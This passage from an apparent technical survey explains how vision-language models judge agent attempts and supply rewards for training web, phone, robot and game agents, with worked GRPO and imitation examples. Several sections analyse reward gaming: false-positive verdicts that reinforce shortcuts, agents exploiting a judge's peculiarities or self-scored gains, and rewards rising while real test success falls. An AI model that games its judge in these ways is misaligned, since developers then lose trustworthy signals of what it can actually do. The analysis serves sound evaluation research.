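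Du and colleagues gave Flamingo extra training on human labels and compared it with detectors that other teams had designed for each setting. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50%. In a simulated house, the two models did about equally well on familiar tasks. On tasks with new objects, actions or arrangements, Flamingo scored 59.3% and the purpose-built detector 49.9%. On a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears, a change of camera lowered the purpose-built detector's score for inserting a large gear from 99.1% to 50.9%, while Flamingo's fell only from 95.0% to 89.7%. Flamingo's general training helped much more with a new view of a known task than with a new instruction. Without the extra training on human labels, Flamingo scored close to chance in the simulated house.

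A year later, *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4V, without extra training, to judge web and phone agents. Most prompted judges still have the same parts.

### How a recording becomes a reward

Suppose a web agent has just finished trying to add the cheapest opaque phone case to the cart. Pan and colleagues' judge would receive the instruction, a text list of the agent's actions, the last screenshot and the agent's final message to the user. The list might show that the agent searched for "opaque phone case", sorted the results and clicked one. The screenshot would show the cart.

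The prompt gives rules for judging three types of task. If the user wanted information, the agent's message must contain it or state that it isn't available. If the user wanted to reach a page or change something on the site, the judge should examine the actions and the final page, and can ignore the message. The phone case task belongs to the last type, so a confident claim to have found the cheapest case should get the agent no credit. The prompt also includes a warning about missing steps. For example, an agent that has to list a shop's most-searched items has probably failed if it never sorted them by number of searches.

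The judge replies in two lines. The first contains its reasoning and the second the word "success" or "failure", which a short piece of code turns into 1 or 0. The whole process is

R(q, τ) = parse(VLM(prompt, q, select(τ))),

where "select" chooses which parts of the trajectory the VLM receives and "parse" reads a number from its answer. Developers can therefore change the reward considerably without changing the VLM.

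The answer can take other forms. Kim and colleagues ask for a whole number from 0 to 3 and use it directly as the reward. If the reply is anything else, the system discards it and skips the update that depended on it. For iPhone tasks, Pan and colleagues judge each step separately, as "towards-the-goal", "away-from-the-goal", "goal-reached" or "not-sure". The step that completes a task earns 1, a step that makes progress earns a fixed, nonnegative reward, and a step that contributes nothing earns a negative reward. They prompt the judge to choose "not-sure" when in doubt.

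Pan and colleagues gave their judge only the last screenshot in most experiments, because earlier screenshots hadn't improved its verdicts in preliminary tests. They suspected that the models of the time handled long inputs badly. In the phone-case example, the action list may show that the agent clicked on a product but not what the others cost. The judge then can't check whether the agent sorted the list correctly and chose the first opaque case in it.

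Developers usually sample video frames at even intervals. People in the Playhouse took an average of 39 seconds per request, so 30 evenly spaced frames would be about 1.3 seconds apart and five frames nearly 10 seconds apart. In 10 seconds, an agent could drop a cup and pick it up again between two frames. Missing the drop would hardly matter if the instruction was to set the cup down nearby, but it would if the agent was told to carry the cup without dropping it.

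Pan and colleagues also tried dividing the work between two models. A small VLM described the screenshot, and a language model read the description and gave the verdict. They withheld the user's instruction from the VLM because the instruction made it more likely to report details that suited the task but were not on the screen. A judge that reads the instruction and the images together could be prone to the same mistake.

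The table shows how often each judge's verdicts matched hand-written tests on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and human judgements on Android phones.

| Judge | WebArena | Android |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, from the screenshot | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Description, then GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Description, then Mixtral (open-weight) | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| Qwen-VL-chat (open-weight), from the screenshot | 68.0% | 70.2% |

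The WebArena figures are less impressive than they look because the agent succeeded on only about 14% of the tasks. A judge that always answered "failure" would have been right about 86% of the time but useless for training, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when successes are rare.

The judge's effect on agents is better evidence. When the GPT-4V judge rejected an attempt on WebArena, Pan and colleagues had the agent reflect on what went wrong and try again. Up to three rounds of this raised the agent's success rate from 15.6% to about 20%, a relative gain of 29%. The benchmark's own tests, not the judge, measured this gain. Wrongly rejecting a success did more damage here than accepting a failure, because an agent that retried a task it had already completed nearly always failed the second time.

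They also trained phone agents to imitate only the steps the judge had approved. On iPhones, this raised the number of completed tasks from 8 to 14 out of 52. Training on all the agent's attempts without a judge raised it to 11, so the judge accounts for about half of the improvement. On Android, the agent completed 15 of 96 tasks before training, an average of 18.9 after training without the judge, and an average of 26.0 after training with it.

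Pan and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from each judge. About half of the mistakes by the judges based on GPT-4 and GPT-4V came from faulty reasoning, and about 30% came from ambiguous tasks or success criteria. Misreading the screenshot caused only about 5% of the GPT-4V judge's mistakes. Stronger models should make fewer reasoning errors, but they still can't work out what the user meant if the instruction is ambiguous. In about 10% of the correct verdicts that Pan and colleagues checked, the judge was right for the wrong reason.

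### Progress on shuffled frames

A single judgment at the end doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked a general VLM to estimate progress in every frame. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, the obvious method of showing the video in order and asking for a percentage at each frame produced steadily rising numbers for almost any video, including failed attempts and videos that didn't match the task description. The model could ignore what a frame showed because the frame's position was enough to produce a plausible answer.

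Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes this shortcut by shuffling the frames. The VLM receives the task description and the first frame, labeled as 0% progress. It then receives 30 frames in random order, and for each one it describes the frame and estimates progress as a percentage. The first frame has to stay in place because many videos would look just as plausible backwards. For example, a video of a robot putting a cup on a table, played in reverse, looks like a robot picking one up.

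A program puts the percentages back into the true order and calculates their rank correlation with time, which Ma and colleagues call value-order correlation. It is 1 if the estimated progress rises from each frame to the next, and −1 if it falls throughout. Suppose a robot has to bring a cup to the table. If the VLM's estimates for five frames are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, the correlation is 1. If the robot drops the cup and the estimates are 10, 50, 30, 45 and 20%, the correlation by Spearman's formula is 0.1. Ma and colleagues treat an attempt as successful if the correlation reaches a threshold, usually 0.5.

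The correlation measures the order of the estimates, not their size. If a robot moves steadily towards the table and stops halfway, the VLM might estimate its progress at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. These estimates also have a correlation of 1, although none is above 50%. A developer who wants to know whether the cup arrived also needs to look at the last estimate.

Shuffling made the estimates more informative. With shuffling, successful attempts mostly scored high and failures were spread across the whole range, whereas without it the correlations for the two groups had almost the same distribution. Showing all the frames together also helped. On one large set of robot demonstrations, the average correlation was 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the VLM rated each frame on its own.

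The method worked less well on harder tasks. On 250 tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress or removing gears, the median correlation for successful human demonstrations was only 0.12. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one other demonstration of the same task with its correct percentages. Examples from a different task also helped, though less. Adding one demonstration takes little effort, but using one from the same task brings back a little of the need for labels for each task. The measure also suits only tasks whose frames have a natural order, which may exclude wiping or stirring.

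Ma and colleagues then compared GVL with showing the same kind of VLM the full video and asking whether the robot had succeeded. About half of the simulated attempts succeeded. GVL's accuracy was 71%, or 75% with one example, while the VLM's direct answers were right 62% of the time. Asking the VLM to reason before answering raised that only to 63%.

The paper is less clear about whether the judge's mistakes made it too strict or too lenient. For the plain question it reports a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.73, where recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepts. In 1,000 attempts with 500 successes, that recall means the judge accepted 365 successes. For those to be only 33% of everything it accepted, it would have had to accept about 1,100 attempts, more than the total. If the precision and recall columns were swapped, the figures would roughly fit the reported accuracy,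 and the plain question would have made the judge too strict. The text describes the error both ways, first as a bias towards answering "failure" and later as a large number of accepted failures.

### Telling the judge what the agent did

A video may not show whether the agent caused a change in the scene. Kim and colleagues' method, ALVA, gives the VLM the agent's executed commands along with the frames. They tested it in simulated kitchens, bathrooms, living rooms and bedrooms. Every instruction had two parts, and an attempt could last up to 50 steps.

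ALVA rates an attempt in two stages. It first arranges the frames into images of 10 frames each, so that no image becomes too large, and marks each frame with its time step. It then prompts the VLM to describe what changed from frame to frame, given the commands and the instruction. In the second stage, the VLM receives the combined descriptions and the instruction, but no images, and gives a score from 0 for no progress to 3 for full completion.

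For the coffee cup, the first stage might record that the water started running after the agent used the tap. The second stage can then check each part of the instruction against this record. A developer can also read the record to see whether a wrong score came from misreading the images or from judging the record badly.

The researchers collected about 500 attempts in each type of room and counted a score of 3 as acceptance. They then removed parts of the input to see what each part contributed.

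| What the judge received | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 92.3% | 35.5% |
| Video and time steps | 97.3% | 38.3% |
| Video and commands | 99.3% | 56.0% |
| Video, time steps and commands | 99.5% | 63.8% |

The judge seldom accepted failures even without the commands. The commands mainly helped it recognise successes. Even with them, it missed more than a third of the successes, usually by giving a 2 when it could not confirm that an action had caused the change it detected. A 2 harms training less than a rejection would, because the agent still receives 2 points out of 3.

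Kim and colleagues trained agents on these scores and compared them with agents trained on older kinds of reward. They report each agent's best success rate during training, averaged over the four types of room. Agents trained on CLIP's similarity between the last frame and the instruction reached 3.0%, those trained on RoboCLIP's similarity for the whole video reached 29.3%, those trained on ALVA reached 57.8%, and those trained on the simulator's own success signal reached 75.3%. The simulator determined success in every case, so these figures do not depend on the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

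This is good evidence that a VLM's verdict on a whole attempt can be a far better reward than a similarity score. It is weaker evidence for using two stages, because the experiments didn't include a judge that watched the video and gave its verdict in one step. All the agents started with recordings of human demonstrations, and objects were easier to see in the simulation than they would be in a real home. Commands may be less informative on a physical robot, where a command to close the gripper doesn't guarantee that it is holding anything.

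Speed is another limit. The first stage alone took about 25 seconds, which is fast enough to rate a finished attempt but too slow to give a reward at every step.

### SIMA 2's self-improvement

SIMA 2 uses a prompted judge in worlds where the agent has not trained before. The SIMA Team first trained the agent, a small Gemini model, mainly on recordings of human players, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could verify. Commercial games rarely expose their internal state, so the checks there relied on evidence such as on-screen text and could cover only outcomes that produced it.

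For self-improvement in a new world, Gemini models set the tasks and rate the attempts, which people had done before. One model, the task setter, proposes a task that the agent could probably do in its current situation, and can use the agent's past scores to focus on weak skills. The agent attempts the task, and another Gemini model rates the video from 0 to 100. The team adds the rated attempts to a dataset, trains the agent on it and repeats the cycle.

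The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so, with unnecessary actions lowering the score. The team tuned the prompt using human preferences between pairs of attempts from a small dataset, so the system uses human feedback only to set up the judge. Such preferences can test whether the scores rank attempts correctly, but not whether 50 is the right threshold for success.

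The team tried this in ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village, which they had kept out of the agent's earlier training. They started with a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, sleeping in the shelter and opening the workshop hut's menu. At first the agent scored 50 or more on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with at least several hours' experience of the game. It learned, for example, to find a rain collector and put out a campfire.

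These scores came from the same judge that supplied the training signal. If Gemini tends to overrate a certain kind of failed attempt, training will make such attempts more common and the scores will rise. The rubric also rewards directness, so an agent can gain points by finishing the same tasks with fewer detours. That would be an improvement, but it wouldn't mean that the agent could complete more tasks. The comparison with people has the same weakness, because Gemini also scored their recordings and only the agent had trained on Gemini's ratings. The team had written program checks for some tasks in ASKA and used them to compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor, SIMA 1, but it reported the self-improvement results in Gemini's scores.

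In the next experiment, the team let the task setter choose the tasks but steered it towards skills that help a player advance, such as gathering resources, crafting and building. ASKA's crafting menu differed from those in the training games, and the agent struggled with it until the task setter made it practise. As a more independent test, a person gave the agent instructions for working through the game's technology tree, the sequence of things a player must make or build to unlock the next ones. The trained agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

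Whether a shelter exists in the game doesn't depend on the score Gemini would give the video, so the technology-tree test is the strongest evidence that the agent learned useful skills from Gemini's ratings. But it is one measure in one game, and the choice of instructions may have affected how far the agent got. The test also doesn't show how accurate the scores on the fixed tasks were.

The team then moved to Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds from a description or a picture. A program to check success would be especially hard to write here, because a neural network produces the scenes and no game engine keeps a list of what is in them. The agent trained on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and improved on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks in natural scenes, such as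 finding a red mushroom, even though it had not trained in those scenes.

The test scenes show that the agent learned more than the layout of particular streets. They are less useful for finding errors in the judge, because Gemini scored these attempts too. If Gemini gives too much credit for walking towards an object without reaching it, it may do so in a forest as well as in a city. In the team's other evaluations, five people rated each video of a game task that had no program check. Rating the Genie 3 recordings the same way would show how much of the improvement people can also see.

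## How a rating changes the agent: imitation, policy gradients and preferences

A training algorithm turns the judge's verdict into a change in the agent's policy. The policies in this section are neural networks that give every possible next action a probability, and training raises some of these probabilities and lowers others. The algorithm can imitate the attempts that the judge accepted, compare several attempts at the same task, or favour the actions in whichever of two recordings the judge preferred. The choice of algorithm affects how much the agent learns from its failures and how much damage a wrong verdict does.

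### Copying the accepted attempts

In filtered imitation, the agent attempts many tasks, the judge rates the attempts, and the developers train the policy to reproduce the accepted ones action by action. The loss is

loss = −Σ R(q, τ) Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ).

The outer sum runs over trajectories and the inner sum over the steps of each one. The action at step t is aₜ, and hₜ is the instruction and everything the agent had seen and done by then. R is 1 for an accepted trajectory and 0 for a rejected one, so rejected trajectories add nothing to the loss. Suppose the agent sorted the phone cases by price in an accepted attempt, and the policy gave that action a probability of 0.2. The action then adds −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61 to the loss, and raising its probability to 0.5 reduces this to 0.69. Apart from the judge, the method requires nothing beyond what is needed to imitate human demonstrations.

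Pan and colleagues trained their phone agents this way, and the number of completed tasks rose by 75% on iPhones and 73% on Android. On iPhones, the agent made 737 attempts at 80 training tasks, and Pan and colleagues kept individual steps that the judge approved rather than whole attempts. People who checked 50 of the judge's step ratings agreed with 43. The agent made all its attempts before training began, so the data contained few examples of situations that only a better agent would reach.

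Online training removes this limit because the agent makes new attempts after each update. In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a small agent on up to 64 emulated Android phones at once, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. After imitating human demonstrations, the agent succeeded at 17.7% of shopping tasks. Filtered imitation with online attempts raised this to 57.8%, and DigiRL's own method to 67.2%. Websites also change while an agent is in use. When Bai and colleagues stopped updating a trained agent, its success rate fell within days, while an agent that continued to train maintained its success rate.

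DigiRL still copies actions, but it selects them more carefully. A small network predicts the agent's chance of success from the instruction alone, and the method favours successes where the predicted chance was low. A success counts as 1, so it exceeds a prediction of 0.9 by only 0.1 but a prediction of 0.2 by 0.8. Plain filtered imitation weights both successes equally, so much of its training goes to tasks the agent can already do.

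The judge whose ratings trained these agents also scored them, so Bai and colleagues had people rate the same attempts. For almost every agent, the success rates from the judge and from people differed by less than 3 percentage points. This is good evidence that the improvement was real, but weaker evidence that individual verdicts were right, because a false positive and a false negative cancel out in a success rate.

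In *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) also let a model choose the tasks. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, proposed tasks for well-known websites from little more than their names. It then judged each attempt from the last three screenshots and the agent's final answer. The agent, which had 7 billion parameters, learned to copy its accepted attempts, including the reasoning it had written before each action. Its success rate rose from 14.9% to 22.3% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. Claude 3 Sonnet scored that test too, but the agent's success rate also rose from 18.0% to 24.6% on a simplified version of WebArena, where programs checked the results.

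The judge in this method can be worse at the tasks than the agent. Qwen2VL-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, completed 7.5% of the simplified WebArena tasks. When Zhou and colleagues used it to propose and judge tasks, the agent's success rate still rose from 18.0% to 23.1%. They attribute this to a gap between a model's ability to judge a task and its ability to complete it. For example, a model may recognise the right product in a shopping cart but be unable to find it in the shop.

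*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) also uses online filtered imitation, but with a larger supply of tasks. It provides nearly 300,000 tasks on real websites, with rubrics for judging the attempts, and runs many browsers without making them wait for one another. The researchers tested their agent only on websites it had never visited in training.

The attempts can come from a stronger model instead of the agent. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, had Gemini 3 Pro attempt 3,000 tasks and then judge the recordings using hints about the expected result. It accepted 2,322 attempts. Training on these raised a 9-billion-parameter agent's success rate on WebArena from 31.0% to 41.5%. Training on almost all the attempts, without a filter, raised it to 37.0%, the same as training on only 715 accepted attempts. Filtering therefore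 helped about as much as quadrupling the data, though Lù and Reddy did not measure how many failures the filter let through.

Filtered imitation simply discards rejected attempts. *OpenWebRL* compares an agent trained online in this way with one trained from the same starting point using a policy gradient. The imitating agent's success rate on test tasks fell steadily to below 30%, while the other agent's rose to over 50%. The comparison is imperfect because only the policy-gradient run skipped tasks on which every attempt had received the same reward.

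### Comparing attempts at the same task

A policy-gradient method changes the policy in the direction that most increases J(π), the average reward. That direction is

∇J = E[R(q, τ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)],

where ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity grows fastest as the network's weights change. When R is 0 or 1 and the attempts are fresh, one step in this direction is the same as one step of filtered imitation, since only accepted attempts contribute. But subtracting a fixed number from every reward leaves the average direction unchanged. If the number lies between 0 and 1, accepted attempts have a positive weight and rejected ones a negative weight, so training also makes the actions in rejected attempts less likely.

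Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training language models on mathematics, takes this number from the agent's other attempts at the same task. The agent attempts the task G times, and attempt i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / std,

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the G rewards. Suppose an agent tries eight times to buy the cheapest opaque phone case, and the judge accepts three attempts. The mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each accepted attempt has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each rejected attempt has −0.375 / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. The table gives the advantages for other numbers of accepted attempts.

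| Accepted, out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Suppose one of the three accepted attempts was a false positive, in which the agent put the first search result in the cart without looking at any prices. Its advantage is +1.29, the same as for the two real successes. With correct verdicts, only the two real successes would have been accepted, each with an advantage of +1.73, and the other six attempts would each have had −0.58. The mistake therefore makes training reinforce the shortcut instead of discouraging it, and reinforce the real successes less strongly. It does the most damage on hard tasks, where the false positive may be the only accepted attempt in the group. Its advantage is then +2.65, and training also discourages whatever the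 agent did in the other seven.

When the judge accepts all eight attempts, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The agent learns nothing from the group, whether the attempts were real successes or false positives, whereas filtered imitation would have copied all eight. The agent also learns nothing from eight rejections, so developers often discard groups with uniform verdicts and collect others until they have enough with mixed verdicts. An agent that succeeds half the time produces mixed verdicts in 94% of groups of five, but one that succeeds 5% of the time does so in only 23%. Discarding uniform groups therefore concentrates training on tasks that the agent can do sometimes but not reliably.

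GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. Let ρ be the current probability of a token, a word or piece of a word that the agent wrote, divided by its probability when the agent made the attempt. For each token, training maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) A),

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. *OpenWebRL* uses ε₁ = 0.2 and ε₂ = 0.28. If a token in an accepted attempt had a probability of 0.50, raising it above 0.64 brings no further gain. In a rejected attempt, there is nothing to gain from lowering it below 0.40. The limits matter because developers usually update the policy several times on the same attempts, which become worse evidence about the policy as it changes.

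### One verdict for many actions

A verdict covers the whole attempt, but the policy chooses one action at a time. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is the credit assignment problem. OpenWebRL's version of GRPO gives every action in a trajectory the same advantage. If an accepted attempt included a pointless visit to the reviews page, that visit also gets +1.29. If an attempt was rejected because the agent chose a transparent case, the good searching and sorting by price that came before also get −0.77.

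Comparing attempts corrects some of this. Suppose the agent sorted by price in all three accepted attempts and in one of the five rejected ones. The advantages for sorting add up to 3 × 1.29 − 0.77 ≈ 3.1. If it visited the reviews page in one accepted attempt and two rejected ones, the advantages for that visit add up to about −0.3. Training then favours sorting and slightly discourages visiting the reviews page, although the judge rated neither action individually. An action that occurs once in every attempt gets a total of zero, even if the task is impossible without it. Longer attempts contain more actions that had nothing to do with the verdict, so it takes more groups to separate those from the ones that mattered.

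Having the judge rate every step instead of only the outcome has produced mixed results. Zhou and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet rate whether each step brought the agent closer to its goal, then trained the agent to copy the approved steps. The agent performed worse after this training than before it. The judge approved too many steps, and it described things that were not there more often than when it judged only outcomes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that rating a step is harder than rating the final result. The phone agents of Pan and colleagues did improve with step ratings, but the experiments did not include an agent trained on outcome verdicts, so they do not show which kind of rating works better.

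Bai and colleagues instead estimate the value of each step from the outcome verdicts. They train a second network, V, to predict from the screen and the instruction whether the attempt will succeed. A click that raises the predicted chance probably helped. If n steps remain after the current one and r is the final verdict, the advantage of any step before the last is

A = βⁿr + (1 − βⁿr)(V(next screen) − V(current screen)),

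where β is a number between 0 and 1. Near the end of a successful attempt, the verdict dominates, and earlier on the change in V matters more. Take β = 0.5 and a click with three steps remaining in an accepted attempt, so that βⁿ = 0.125. If the click raised V from 0.3 to 0.4, its advantage is 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.1 ≈ 0.21. If it lowered V from 0.4 to 0.2, the advantage is 0.125 − 0.875 × 0.2 = −0.05. DigiRL copies only steps whose advantage is greater than 1 divided by the maximum number of steps. With a maximum of ten, it would copy the helpful click and leave out the harmful one, even though both belonged to accepted attempts.

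Bai and colleagues report that these step-level advantages made training 12% more efficient. The advantages also reintroduce part of a learned reward model, since a network fitted to the judge's verdicts now scores the steps. If V overvalues screens that merely look promising, the agent will learn to reach them. GRPO needs no such network, but the agent has to attempt each task several times.

### Learning from preferences without a reward

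Developers who have only preferences usually fit a reward model to them first. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) showed how to fit the policy directly to the preferences.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model means assuming that the preferred segment probably has more reward. Hejna and colleagues instead assume that it probably has less regret, meaning that its actions came closer to what the best policy would have achieved. For example, one clip might show a robot that starts beside a cup and fumbles, and another a robot that starts across the room and heads straight for the cup. The first robot may collect more reward for being close, but the second has less regret because it makes better choices.

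Write A*(s, a) for the advantage of action a in situation s under the best policy: how much more reward the agent can expect after taking a than it could expect in s on average. To connect this to the policy, Hejna and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, under which an agent also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. If α sets the size of the bonus, the best policy π* satisfies

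A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s).

The policy's own probabilities therefore contain the advantages, and α log π can take the place of A* in the formula for preferences. For a segment σ, let

S(σ) = Σₜ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where γ discounts later steps. The loss for a pair in which the judge preferred σ₁ to σ₂ is

loss = −log [exp(S(σ₁)) / (exp(S(σ₁)) + exp(λS(σ₂)))].

This looks like the Bradley-Terry loss, but it sums the policy's log-probabilities over each segment instead of predicted rewards. Lowering the loss raises the probabilities of the actions in the preferred segment relative to those in the other, so the method needs no reward model.

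Suppose each segment has two actions, and set α, γ and λ to 1, so that exp(S) is the product of the action probabilities. The policy gives the actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, and those in the other segment 0.5 and 0.4, so the products are 0.06 and 0.20. The formula then gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.06 / 0.26 ≈ 0.23, and the loss is 1.47. If training swaps the two products, the probability rises to 0.77 and the loss falls to 0.26.

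With λ = 1, halving both products would leave the loss unchanged, so the policy could drift towards actions that appear in neither recording. Setting λ below 1 makes the loss rise when both products shrink, which keeps the policy closer to recorded behaviour.

Luu and colleagues applied this objective to a VLM's preferences. For each simulated robot-arm task, they drew 10,000 pairs of segments from existing recordings, and Gemini took about ten hours to compare them. They found that leaving out ties often gave better policies. To make the policy less sensitive to wrong labels, they also adjusted dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

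They argue against using a reward model because its errors pass first to the network that estimates future reward and then to the policy. Training directly on preferences gives errors fewer steps to pass through. But it also leaves no reward model to test before use, and a wrong preference affects the policy immediately. The objective also doesn't distinguish success from failure, so if both robots drop the cup, training still raises the probability of what the better one did.

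### A web agent trained on live websites

*OpenWebRL* uses filtered imitation to prepare an agent and GRPO to improve it. The main agent is a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The researchers took tasks from WebGym and removed near-duplicates, tasks on unstable websites and tasks that overlapped with the test benchmarks. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model then attempted each remaining task four times, and GPT-4.1 judged the attempts. From the accepted attempts, the researchers chose 412 short trajectories on 70 websites and trained the main agent to copy them. They then used about 2,200 tasks for GRPO.

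During GRPO, the agent works on live websites, and rules score the clearest cases without calling the judge. An attempt gets −1 if it ends because the agent repeatedly wrote commands that the browser could not read. It gets 0 if the agent ran out of steps or never gave a final answer. Otherwise, GPT-4.1 judges the attempt. Its input includes three recent screenshots and the browser's response to each action. A verdict of "SUCCESS" earns 1 and "NOT SUCCESS" earns 0. The program checks for "NOT SUCCESS" first because that phrase contains "SUCCESS". If the judge fails to respond in time, the researchers can exclude the attempt from training instead of counting it as a failure.

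In one example, the agent had to find the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. It searched for dentists, applied the rating filter and named one 0.2 miles away. But the website was searching around Quincy, a different town in Washington state, and the agent never changed the location. The distilled judge, a smaller model that can replace GPT-4.1, found the town's name in the screenshots and rejected the attempt. A judge that read only the agent's answer could easily have accepted it.

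OpenWebRL used 48 groups of five attempts in each round of training, after removing groups in which all the rewards were equal. The main training ran for 90 rounds with at most 15 steps per attempt, followed by 50 rounds with at most 30. OpenWebRL sums the loss over the steps of an attempt instead of averaging it, because averaging would give each step of a long attempt less weight and weaken the signal from harder tasks.

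A typical run needed 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1, which cost about $545, or 1.3 cents per verdict. To avoid this cost, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter distilled judge to reproduce GPT-4.1's reasoning and verdicts on 12,500 of the agent's attempts. At the same price per call, those labels would have cost about $160, so the distilled judge could save money from the first run, excluding the cost of training and running it. It gave the same verdict as GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 other attempts. This measures agreement with GPT-4.1, so mistakes that both judges make count as correct.

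The table shows success rates on three benchmarks that use live websites. WebVoyager has 595 tasks in the version used here, Online-Mind2Web has 300 longer tasks on 136 websites, and DeepShop has 150 shopping tasks with several requirements each.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B agent before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| After imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% |
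| After GRPO with GPT-4.1 as judge | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| After GRPO with the distilled judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% |
| 235B model that supplied the demonstrations | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% |

The small agent overtook the model it had first imitated, so it must have learned something from its own attempts that was not in the demonstrations. The agents trained with the two judges averaged 68.4% and 68.3%, but their results differed on individual benchmarks. The distilled judge's agent scored about 5 points higher on DeepShop, a difference of only seven tasks that could be chance. It scored about 5 points lower on WebVoyager, where chance is a less likely explanation because the benchmark has four times as many tasks.

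These scores came from o4-mini on Online-Mind2Web and GPT-4o on the other two benchmarks, with no program check or human rater. The rewards came from a different model, GPT-4.1, so the agent cannot have raised its score simply by learning that model's peculiarities. But all three are OpenAI models and may tend to accept the same kinds of failure.

The researchers also trained agents with one part of the method changed. All the versions in the next table started from the same imitation-trained agent, and the last three used attempts of at most 15 steps.

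| Version | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|
| 15-step attempts, then 30-step attempts | 67.0% |
| 30-step attempts throughout | 65.4% |
| 15-step attempts throughout | 65.0% |
| 10-step attempts throughout | 60.7% |
| Two recent screenshots instead of one | 65.3% |
| No text describing the effect of each action | 57.0% |
| No access to the agent's earlier reasoning | 41.3% |

Removing the agent's earlier reasoning from its input caused the largest drop in performance. Only the latest screenshot stays in the input, so this reasoning is the agent's main record of the prices and products it has already seen. The starting agent had also learned to work with its earlier reasoning, which may explain part of the drop. Adding a second screenshot made little difference on this benchmark and increased the computing time from about 240 to 400 GPU hours.

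An agent that began with 1,900 less carefully chosen demonstrations improved quickly, but levelled off below the one that began with 412. Starting GRPO with no demonstrations left the agent about 10 points behind throughout training. Two passes over each batch of attempts worked better than one, but with three passes the reward stayed high while success on the test tasks peaked early and then fell.

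The choice of judge had a larger effect than most of these settings. When the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model as the judge without training it on GPT-4.1's verdicts, the agent earned higher rewards but succeeded at far fewer test tasks.

On live websites, attempts can also fail because of problems with the site. Of 100 failed attempts sampled from test runs, 51 failed because of problems such as pages that would not load or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. These runs did not use a paid service that helps browsers get past blocks. If such a problem affects one attempt in a training group, the agent may get a negative advantage for sensible actions.

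*Weblica* deals with this problem in two ways. It trains agents on recorded or artificial websites, which are more stable, and it lets the judge label an attempt "website failure" instead of "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers discard attempts with that label. The judge, GPT-4o, receives every screenshot and action along with written criteria for the task, and it agreed with human raters 88% of the time. Each training step uses four attempts at each of 256 tasks, so it requires up to 1,024 verdicts. If 12% of verdicts are wrong and the errors are independent, about 40% of the groups of four contain at least one wrong verdict.

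Even with this many errors, imitation followed by a variant of GRPO raised the success rate of an agent with 8 billion parameters from 28.6% to 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web. OpenWebRL reached 67.0%, but comparing the two results is not a fair test of the judges because the projects used different versions of Qwen3-VL and different training websites, and OpenWebRL ran its tests through the paid browser service.

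## The case for checks written as programs

A VLM judge can accept one attempt and reject a nearly identical one. In GRPO, this inconsistency becomes training signal. If an agent makes the same mistake in all eight attempts and the judge happens to accept one, that attempt gets a large positive advantage even though it was no different from the rest. A program that reads the state of the environment gives all eight attempts the same verdict, so the agent learns nothing from the group. The program also costs almost nothing to run, unlike OpenWebRL's GPT-4.1 judge. A confident final message can't change the program's verdict, because the program doesn't have to read the message.

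These advantages depend on the program having access to the environment's state. A program can read everything it needs from a spreadsheet file or a test copy of a shop. Commercial games rarely provide that access, so many checks in SIMA 2's main training had to rely on evidence such as on-screen text.

### Checking the cart

In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 94 imitation web applications, including several shops, for training agents. A developer can set the state of each application before an attempt and read it afterwards. A single request returns the starting state, the current state and a list of the fields that changed.

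Suppose one of these shops sells a transparent phone case for $6 and opaque ones for $9, $9 and $14, and the catalogue records which cases are opaque. A check for "add the cheapest opaque phone case to the shopping cart" could work as follows:

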